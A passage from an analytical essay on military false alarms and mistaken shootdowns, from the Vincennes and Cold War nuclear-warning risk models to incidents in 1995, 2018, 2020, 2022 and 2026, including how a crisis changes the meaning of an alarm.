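Other critics blamed the ship's command. *Newsweek* journalists quoted by Roberts described "an overeager captain" and reported that some in the Navy called the ship "Robocruiser". Officials first said the *Vincennes* had been in international waters, hurrying to help a merchant ship. But no merchant ship had asked for help that morning, and Fogarty's report records that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the fight. Crowe was also wrong when he first said publicly that the airliner had been diving outside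 its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out.

If Rogers was an aggressive captain, that would help explain why his ship was in a gunfight under a civilian air route. It would explain less about why he fired on the aircraft, because he let it come ten miles closer than he had planned and the ship sent repeated warnings. Fogarty and his reviewers found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. Crist had censured one officer, but Carlucci told him to withdraw the censure, and the U.S. Department of Defense disciplined nobody.

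The reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, since Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft coming straight at him and not answering. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crist's view is more persuasive, because Rogers had already held his fire once when a sign of attack was missing. A report that the aircraft was climbing would have given him another reason to wait, though he had less than a minute left.

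### How the two cases compare with nuclear warning

The original error in 1983 was in navigation. The airliner was off course, and Soviet radar tracked it correctly. In 1988 the airliner was where it should have been, and the ship's data were largely right apart from the stray transponder reply, but people misread or misreported them. Radar could not show the type of aircraft in either case, and the operators on the *Vincennes* could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

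Both forces also took silence as a sign of hostility, although their warnings were unlikely to get through. Osipovich's shells were nearly invisible. The *Vincennes* sent five of her nine warnings on a military frequency that airliners did not normally answer. The other four went out on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor. Even if the pilot heard them, he might not have known they were meant for him, because they were addressed to an unidentified aircraft on a certain course and speed. The ship could not easily call air traffic control, because her only suitable radio was tuned to the distress frequency and changing its preset channels could take an hour.

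After 1983, ICAO revised its rules for fighters intercepting civilian aircraft. Those changes could not help flight 655 because no fighter was close enough to look at it. ICAO did not publish a manual on military activities that endanger civilian flights until after the 1988 shootdown.

Nuclear warning systems have more layers of checking than were present in either shootdown. In June 1980, officers at the Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD and compare a false display with reports from the sensors. Rogers also consulted a superior, but the commander in Bahrain knew only what the *Vincennes* had told him, so his agreement added no independent check. The threshold for launching nuclear weapons is also much higher. A local commander could order an attack on one aircraft, as happened again in 2020 when Iranian air-defence forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. A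 nuclear launch would normally need a decision by national leaders, who would know that a mistake could kill millions and bring retaliation.

These layers would help less if leaders received an operator's interpretation as fact. On the *Vincennes*, "possible F-14" became "F-14" within about a minute, and the officer who advised Rogers passed on the reported descent without checking the readout in front of him. Nuclear warning crews also work against a deadline, and their superiors may punish delay more readily than a false alarm. American warning crews reportedly lost their posts for taking eight minutes to assess confusing data. The officers on Sakhalin and the captain of the *Vincennes* likewise knew of colleagues who had been reprimanded for failing to act.

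## How political tension changes the reading of a warning

The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack that weekend and wrongly thought they saw one. Still, it was not unreasonable to let recent threats affect how they judged an unidentified aircraft. Missile-warning officers face the same problem with much more at stake. From the mid-1980s, several researchers tried to calculate the danger of a false alarm in calm periods and in crises. Their estimates differ enormously, largely because they had to guess how people would behave.

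### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the chance that an attack is under way once an alarm has sounded. It uses three numbers: how likely an attack seemed before the alarm (the prior probability, *p*), the chance that the warning system would detect a real attack (*d*), and the chance that it would report an attack when there was none (*f*).

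P(attack | alarm) = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The rule divides the chance of a real attack that the system detects by the chance of any alarm at all, real or false.

Suppose that a system detects 95 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in any hour. In a calm period, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be 1 in 100 million. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by about 10,500 to 1, so an officer who saw an alarm should put the chance of an attack at only about 1 in 10,000. In a severe crisis, the prior might rise to 1 in 10,000 an hour, which comes to about a 3 percent chance of an attack over 13 days. The same alarm from the same machine would then mean a 49 percent chance of an attack:

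(0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.49

An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,500 (0.95 ÷ 0.0001), whatever the odds were before. An alarm from a second sensor of the same quality would multiply them by 9,500 again if the two sensors were completely independent.

| | Before any alarm | After one sensor's alarm | After two independent sensors' alarms |
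|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 99.99% |

With these invented figures, a crisis makes a single alarm about as believable as a second sensor would in calm.

Nobody can measure the prior probability of a nuclear attack. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, who applied Bayes' rule to the American command system in 1995, acknowledged in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* that estimates based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". A little doubt about the prior can greatly change how likely an attack seems after an alarm. If an officer believes the period is calm but allows a 1 in 100 chance that it is really a crisis like the one above, his average prior is about 1 in a million. After the alarm, the chance of an attack is nearly 1 in 100, about a hundred times what it would be if he were certain the period was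 calm.

The two sides may also begin with different expectations of an attack. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for the RAND research institute, Barrett describes a one-sided crisis, in which only one country believes there is a crisis. He gives Able Archer as an example, although the evidence that Soviet leaders saw it as a crisis is weaker than he suggests. Officers in the calmer country might not realise how seriously the other side would take a false alarm.

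A crisis can also change how often a warning system gives false alarms. In October 1962 the United States rushed unfinished radars into service, and two of the stations it relied on reported missiles that did not exist. If a crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the 49 percent chance that the warning in the example was real would fall to about 9 percent. Officers who knew this would have good reason to discount a warning.

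### Belief, willingness to act, and misperception

An officer can correctly conclude that an attack has become more likely without becoming more willing to fire. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons from its threshold for doing so. Tension usually raises the inclination, but leaders act only when it reaches the threshold, which depends on factors such as their attitude to nuclear weapons and whether they have other weapons that could serve the same purpose.

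Their term "inclination" combines what leaders believe with what they want. For a warning, it helps to separate the two. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* does this when it describes an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to raise an alarm. She updates the probabilities as signals arrive, but her decision also depends on how fast the crisis is moving and on preferences.

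Suppose a leader would launch only if he were at least 90 percent sure of an attack. At 49 percent he would wait. If he came to fear that he would lose his missiles by waiting, he might lower his threshold to 40 percent, and he would then launch on the same evidence and the same 49 percent estimate. The threshold is much lower for reversible measures, such as the bomber alerts of June 1980.

Misperception is different because it changes the evidence. Operators on the *Vincennes* reported that an aircraft was descending when the ship's own data showed it climbing. If an officer takes an unclear echo for a missile because he expects war, and then finds the missile more believable for the same reason, he has counted the tension twice. His superiors may count it a third time if he reports the missile as a fact.

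### Blair's account of NORAD's rule

According to Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), NORAD combined political and technical evidence from three sources: infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. It gave them, in effect, "equal weight", and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. In peacetime, both satellites and radars therefore had to indicate an attack. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough for the same assessment.

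*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes this passage and adds a detail from Blair's book. NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so in a nuclear crisis it would treat an unexplained failure as a positive indication of attack. A broken radar during a crisis could therefore have met the standard without any sensor detecting a missile. The Strategic Air Command had reasoned similarly in November 1961, when it lost contact with the warning stations and alerted its bases.

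In the worked example, a crisis deserves the same weight as a sensor only because it makes an attack 10,000 times more likely. If it made an attack 100 times more likely, the chance of attack after an alarm from one sensor during a crisis would be just under 1 percent, but officers following the rule would still have reported high confidence.

Blair based the book on discussions with many American and Russian experts, but his words "in effect" suggest that he was describing what the procedure amounted to, not quoting a written rule. His account is hard to check against events because no known American false alarm since the first warning satellites has come during a crisis as severe as that of 1962. A high-confidence assessment would have brought the president into a missile attack conference, but he would still have had to decide whether to launch.

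Russian procedures may also become less demanding in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues, citing a reference work edited by Podvig, write that satellites might matter less once forces were on high alert, and that radar data alone could produce an attack signal. According to the same work, the radars might then have to meet stricter criteria and track targets for longer, which would offset some of the danger.

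### Four reports during the Suez crisis

Strategic intelligence is made up of many separate reports, and in a crisis unrelated ones can look like parts of a single plan. On 5 November 1956 Britain and France were at war with Egypt over the Suez Canal. Moscow had proposed joint military action with the United States to stop them, and had warned London and Paris that it was considering rocket attacks, though not nuclear ones, on both cities. That night the American military headquarters in Europe received four reports:

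- Unidentified aircraft were flying over Turkey, and the Turkish air force was on alert.
- A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were flying over Syria.
- Someone had shot down a British Canberra bomber over Syria.
- The Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles, the strait that leads from the Black Sea towards the Mediterranean.

General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the four reports together might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. All four had innocent explanations. The aircraft reported over Turkey were swans. The fighters over Syria were a routine escort for the Syrian president, who was returning from Moscow, and the escort was much smaller than reported. Mechanical trouble had brought down the Canberra, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

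The four reports were not independent, so an officer who simply multiplied the probabilities of the events would have underestimated the chance of coincidence. If each event had a 1 in 20 chance of happening on an ordinary night, this calculation would have all four coincide about once in 160,000 nights. But the Turkish alert was presumably a response to the unidentified aircraft, so it added little new information. Because Moscow had just threatened to intervene, officers were also more likely to notice Soviet movements, pass them on and connect them with each other. On a quieter night, reports of a naval exercise and a forced landing in Syria might never have reached the same officer.

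An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the four reports just because they had something in common. A real Soviet intervention would have produced related reports too. She would have needed to know how often such a group of reports turned up in a crisis without an attack, and by 1956 there had been too few nuclear crises for anyone to know.

### Marsh's two estimates

In the master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985), a lieutenant in the US Navy, modelled the American warning system under two launch policies. The first let the president fire some of the land-based missiles when a single kind of sensor reported an attack. The second required both satellites and radars to report it. Marsh called the second policy "launch under attack", but it did not require any explosion, so both policies are launch on warning as defined earlier.

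She found six false alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, or about one a year. That is close to the worked example's rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, or 0.88 a year. If the president could act on one sensor and retaliated every time, an accidental war would start after a year on average. Marsh called that year a lower bound, because an alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

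To estimate the risk with two sensors, she calculated how often two unrelated false alarms would overlap. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the alarms would have to overlap for at least the three minutes needed to carry out a launch order, so the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so with one false alarm a year the chance is 27 in 525,600, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, which allowed only nine minutes, she calculated an average wait of 58,400 years.

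These long waits depend on the two alarms being unrelated. Barrett points out in the RAND paper that comparing satellites with radars does not prevent errors that arise outside both, such as the failed chip of June 1980, or events that look like a launch to both. If one false alarm in a thousand had a cause that triggered both kinds of sensor, the average wait would fall from 19,467 years to less than 1,000. Marsh, however, thought her method exaggerated the risk because it let two alarms from the same kind of sensor count as confirmation. Officers in 1979 and 1980 also identified the false alarms caused by the test data and the chip by checking directly with the sensors.

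Marsh assumed peacetime, and Blair's account makes her result much less reassuring. If a crisis could take the place of the second sensor, the one-year figure would apply for as long as the crisis lasted. At an average of one serious false alarm a year, a 30-day crisis would have about an 8 percent chance of including one.

### A 50 percent chance in a lengthy crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) put the danger much higher. They estimated that if the superpowers had adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They thought both sides believed a serious crisis would force them to adopt it, because new missiles with short flight times left almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack.

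Their figure is the chance of a severe alarm under that posture. To get the chance of war, one would have to multiply this figure by the chance that leaders had actually adopted launch on warning and would then carry it out.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for treating every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Sennott and Crissey had assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers could not resolve a false alarm in time. In 1983 NORAD held 255 such conferences, but none led to a threat assessment conference. Marsh attributed the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The count may therefore have risen even though the system was no more likely to mistake something for an attack.

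This kind of estimate depends heavily on the time available for a decision. Barrett and colleagues later assumed that officers take about three and a half minutes on average to resolve such a conference, and that the chance of one remaining unresolved falls exponentially with time. At the 1983 rate, there would be about 21 conferences in a 30-day crisis. On these assumptions, the chance that at least one outlasts a 20-minute decision period is about 7 percent. With 12 minutes it is 49 percent, and with three minutes it is almost certain. An estimate of 50 percent is therefore possible, but only if the decision period is about 12 minutes. The estimate also depends on the few conferences that drag on, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data to check the exponential assumption.

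### The fault tree of 2013

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to analyze how a false alarm could lead to an American or Russian launch. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause an outcome. In a calm period, the alarm would have to reach a threat assessment conference, officers would have to find it convincing enough to bring in the president, and the president would have to decide to launch. For crises, they added another route to launch, in which officers fail to resolve a lower-level alarm before the time for a decision runs out.

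They put the yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia at zero to 6 percent, with 2 percent the most likely figure because there had been one Cuban missile crisis in about 50 years. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew random values from ranges like these 10,000 times.

| | Mean yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Median | Range covering 90% of results |
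|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises account for about half of the average risk in the first row, although under the assumed figures the two countries would be in crisis only about 0.16 percent of the time, or 14 hours in an average year. In this model, an hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

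The weakest inputs are the estimates of how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of no case in which a false alarm had reached a president or general secretary for a launch decision during a crisis. They therefore gave every probability of a launch from zero to 100 percent equal weight, which makes the average 50 percent. For calm periods they had one case, a Russian alarm in 1995 that did not end in a launch, which reduced the average to one third. These averages come mostly from the lack of data, so they are little evidence of how readily a leader would launch.

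Barrett and colleagues recognised that this method probably overstates some probabilities, but thought the whole model might still understate the risk because it omits many ways the system could fail. The model assumes that false alarms are as frequent in calm as in crisis, but the mishaps of October 1962 cast doubt on this. It also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, much of the estimated Soviet risk disappears.

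The absence of nuclear war does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that going 37 years without an accidental war, from 1975 to 2012, is strong evidence only against an average risk above 8 percent a year. The chance of getting through those years without one would have been about 47 percent if the risk were 2 percent a year, and over 99 percent if it were 0.02 percent.

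The comparison of possible remedies may be more useful than the totals. In the crisis-only version, the median risk fell from 0.3 to 0.03 percent a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give officers more time to recognise a false alarm. Both estimates rest on the same uncertain assumptions, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than either number.

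### Can a crisis make officers more careful?

Stanislav Petrov doubted his alarm in September 1983 even though relations were very tense, partly because an American attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. Bayes' rule can take the number of missiles into account. Suppose only one real attack in a thousand would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The alarm in the worked example would then multiply the odds of an attack by 19 instead of 9,500. Even with the crisis prior, the chance of an attack would be only about 0.2 percent.

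Podvig gives two more general reasons for Soviet caution. Operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly. They also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss an alarm that came without one. Distrust of the equipment would still have encouraged caution in a crisis, but after weeks of confrontation, their expectation would have made an alarm more believable. Petrov's decision therefore shows that tension alone does not make people believe an alarm, but it is weak evidence about what he would have done if American and Soviet troops had been about to fight.

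Another reason for caution, according to Marsh, is that officers who have just dismissed one alarm may take a second as further evidence that the equipment is faulty. They may also notice that a predicted impact time has passed while they were still conferring, which helped to expose both false missile reports of 28 October 1962.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, crews at Volk Field took a klaxon for the start of war, while in Washington McNamara recalled a second U-2 after the first went missing. Leaders who can see how close they are to war may demand better evidence before acting, and a pilot or radar operator with one task and little information may act on less. But no leader is known to have faced a serious missile warning during a crisis, so there is no direct evidence of whether a leader's greater caution would outweigh greater fear.

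### What a list of near misses can show about probability

In every near miss, some safeguards failed and at least one held. A list of these episodes is good evidence of what can go wrong and shows that false alarms do happen during crises. But estimating the probability of war also requires knowing how likely the last safeguard was to fail, and the list provides little information about that because it includes only cases in which that safeguard held.

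Baum and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 2008 model by Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford. He multiplied four numbers:

1. the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the one over Cuba (0.06);
2. the chance that such an event becomes a crisis (about one third);
3. the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon;
4. the chance that this use leads to full-scale war.

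Hellman used history to estimate the rate of starting events and the chance that one becomes a crisis. He counted three possible starting events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis. He had to assume the other two probabilities, and gave each a range of 10 to 50 percent. The result is between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year, a 25-fold difference that comes entirely from those two assumptions. Baum and colleagues point out that even the historical figures rest on very few events.

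One study compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened nuclear war but does not calculate a probability from them, because experts disagree too much about how close the incidents came. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many had come quite close, whereas Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War. The list includes the incident aboard submarine B-59, but an analyst who accepts that its captain was about to fire would give it far more weight than one who thinks he briefly lost his temper. Adding more incidents would not settle such disagreements.

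Secrecy makes it hard to estimate how dangerous false alarms were. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. If there were many more alarms than anyone has disclosed, there were more chances for a disaster, but officers also caught more errors, so the average alarm was probably less dangerous than the published cases suggest. Publicised incidents are also unlikely to be typical, because journalists and historians take more interest in a frightening failure than in one that an officer corrected within seconds.

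Counting past wars is also little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war between two nuclear powers. There was one nuclear war in the 72 years before Baum and colleagues wrote, which might suggest a yearly chance of 1 in 72. But that war was in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not have to fear retaliation.

Survivorship also distorts the record, because a sufficiently destructive nuclear war would have left few people to study it. Those who can study it are therefore more likely to find that no such war took place. Suppose the chance of getting through the Cold War without one had been 50 percent, and a war would have left one person in ten alive. Of all the people who might be looking back, 91 percent would see a peaceful record (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)), even though war had been as likely as peace. The distortion would be smaller for a less destructive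 war: if nine people in ten had survived, the figure would be 53 percent, and the peaceful record would be almost as informative as it appears.

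## False alarms and mistaken shots since the Cold War

Incidents since the Cold War offer only a partial test of how much tension matters. Some happened in calm periods and others during a confrontation or a war, but they also differ in who had to decide and which weapons those people controlled.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any launched from the site before. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

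Nothing had malfunctioned. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a Russian newspaper report that the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

Even a single rocket could be alarming. Petrov had dismissed five missiles in 1983 as too few for an attack, but the Russian military had studied the possibility that an attack would begin with one missile, exploded at high altitude to blind the radars. Later Russian articles compared the rocket's path to that of an American submarine-launched missile. But an officer at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and required no extraordinary action.

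The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said on 26 January that he had turned to his nuclear briefcase for the first time during the flight. The briefcase holds a terminal through which Russian leaders can issue the preliminary command. In his account, quoted by Russia Matters, he conferred with the defence minister and generals while they tracked the rocket. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, repeats that aides brought the briefcase to Yeltsin and that Russian nuclear forces went on alert. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

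Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcase that day. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed it. Podvig also cites a message from Bruce Blair as evidence that someone demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation. The newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The warning forces also had reason to look indispensable, because the Strategic Rocket Forces were trying to take them over.

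Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, supports part of Yeltsin's story. He wrote in 1997 that the system had automatically activated the briefcase, but that officers resolved the alarm within minutes and that it reportedly never reached the launch crews. Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he had not witnessed these events himself.

Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he had changed his mind, telling Russia Matters that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin and rating the danger "3 out of 10". His later view is more convincing, since in 25 years nobody without a stake in the story had confirmed Yeltsin's version, though Russia has never officially disclosed the details. Even if the briefcase was active, under the standard procedure its users could have issued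 only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

The doubt also affects the 2013 fault-tree estimate of accidental nuclear war, which relied on 1995 as its only case of a leader facing a launch decision in a calm period. If Yeltsin never faced that decision, the estimate has no such case.

### The Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile throughout its flight. Two days later, India announced that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. An Indian inquiry then found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and in August the government dismissed three of them.

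Pakistani radar operators detected a real missile, so this was not a false alarm. The danger was that Pakistan would mistake an accident for the start of an attack. Pakistan protested, complained that India had not told it immediately, and demanded a joint investigation.

Relations between India and Pakistan were poor but fairly quiet, and a truce had largely held in disputed Kashmir since February 2021. A lone missile that did not explode made little sense as an attack. In May 2025, by contrast, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. If the same accident had happened then, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to suspect a mistake and would have found an Indian explanation hard to believe.

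### The Hawaii alert, January 2018

In 2017, North Korea tested missiles that could probably reach Hawaii, and President Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury". That December, Hawaii resumed testing the sirens that would warn of a nuclear attack. At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the recording that opened the drill contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the text of a real alert, including "this is not a drill".

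During a drill at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, one employee believed the threat was real and sent an alert across the state, telling people that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the emergency alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency had not required a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A misunderstanding between two supervisors had also left the drill without enough supervision.

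The investigators rejected the explanation that the employee had picked the wrong item from a menu, MPR News (2018) reported. That kind of slip could happen on any day, but fear of North Korea may have made the recording more believable. The FCC blamed the employee's failure to hear or understand that it was a test, which neither confirms nor rules out an effect of fear. Tension more clearly explains why the agency was practising for a missile attack, a precaution that created a new opportunity for error, as precautions had in October 1962.

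The alert frightened the public, but it came from a state agency that had no weapons and no role in deciding whether to retaliate. Military commanders had their own sensors, which had not detected a missile.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian commanders expected a counterstrike and, according to World of Aviation, raised the air-defence alert level at around 4 a.m. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had placed anti-aircraft missiles near Tehran's international airport, but the airspace stayed open. A few hours later, a Guard Corps crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

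The missile unit had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned the radar. Iran's aviation authority put the error at 107 degrees, DW reported. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) puts it at 105 degrees. According to the report, the airliner was coming from the airport, to the south-east, but would have appeared on the operator's radar to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

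The false bearing made the mistake unusually hard to spot. An aircraft coming from the airport was probably an airliner, but this one appeared to come from a direction that fitted an American attack. In 1988, by contrast, the *Vincennes* had accurate data showing that Iran Air 655 was climbing.

Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) gives Iran's official explanation, that a misaligned radar and an operator's mistake led to the shootdown. The Canadian investigators agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, but they did not think a misaligned radar should have been enough to bring it down, because a working command system should have caught the error. Iran said the operator had fired without the necessary approval, and the Canadian government had no information to contradict this. Its investigators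 thought the high alert had probably moved authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual, though probably not as far as the operator.

Canada's investigators placed more of the blame on senior officials. Iran had not warned airlines about the missile units, and its only precaution was to require military clearance before each departure. Canada was not neutral, since 55 of its citizens had died and it was seeking reparations. It also relied partly on classified evidence that outsiders cannot check, but its criticism of the decision to keep the airspace open does not depend on that evidence.

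### Misidentifications in the war on Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. People familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. CENTCOM would not comment on the fighter's suspected role.

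On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drones and missiles threatened ships and American forces there. The pilot survived. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that two days after the crash CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that this finding was the military's first public explanation and that the full investigation was still under way.

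In December 2024, the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea while trying to intercept missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Abraham (2026) reports in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* that investigators concluded the causes were insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the naval units.

The deadliest known misidentification of the war came on its first day, when an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. According to Just Security, the school had once been part of a neighbouring naval base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by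 KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target and that CENTCOM used the agency's outdated information to set the coordinates.

An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American press reports. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target data.

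Officials have given different accounts of whether AI contributed to the error. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, according to CCTV, Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. The record was wrong before any software used it, but staff who expected Maven to catch such errors had less reason to look for them. The investigators' findings went to CENTCOM in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon did not publish them. By September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

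The Americans had planned the Minab strike, and the wrong entry had been in their records for years, so the strike was neither a false alarm nor a shot fired in fear. The war made the error deadly and left less time to find it, because Maven produced roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day.

### Comparing the calm and tense cases

Russia and Pakistan did not retaliate in the two calm cases. In the tense ones, Iranian, Kuwaiti and American forces fired on an airliner and at least four friendly jets. This fits the Cold War pattern, but the decisions were very different. An air-defence crew or a fighter pilot can shoot down one aircraft within moments, while Russian or Pakistani retaliation would have meant attacking another nuclear power. No nuclear commander in these cases received a false missile warning during a crisis.

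Mistaken shots also happen in calmer conditions. Abraham notes that American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, and that an Iranian warship hit an Iranian support ship during a 2020 exercise, killing 19 sailors. Tension makes an attack more believable, but poor communication and identification can cause a mistaken shot even without it.

There are too few cases to establish a rate, and they were chosen because they are known. Even if the chance of retaliation in a case like those of 1995 and 2022 were three in four, there would still be a one in 16 chance that both ended peacefully. The tense cases are no better as a sample, because a war gives crews far more occasions to fire and nobody publishes a count of the times they correctly held back. Four other airliners left Tehran safely just before flight 752, and investigators examined those departures only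 because the fifth aircraft was shot down. A government can hardly hide a destroyed airliner, but it can easily keep quiet about a radar alarm that officers dismissed in a few minutes on an uneventful day.

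## Whether more reliable warning makes the remaining false alarms more dangerous

After Russian radars detected the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, many Western experts wanted to help Russia repair its warning system. The Soviet breakup had left most of the warning radars outside Russia. By late 2004 only three of the large modern radars worked, two of them in Azerbaijan and Belarus, and Russia had only three of the five warning satellites needed for minimal coverage of American launches. Arms Control Wonk's *It's broken, so don't fix it* (2005) names Geoff Forden and John Steinbruner among those who cited the 1995 alarm to support improvements. Proposals included finishing a radar near Irkutsk and helping Russia launch satellites. Podvig argued that such repairs would probably make an accidental launch more likely.

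### Distrust as a safeguard

The Soviet warning system had never worked as planned. Its radar network had gaps, and its satellites could not detect missiles launched at sea. Podvig wrote in his article for CISAC that the Soviet military "learned to regard the alarms it generated with suspicion". Soviet procedures therefore concentrated on keeping the command system working through an attack rather than launching at once. When the warning system decayed after 1991, officers had even less reason to trust it, so an alarm, real or false, became less likely to lead to a launch.

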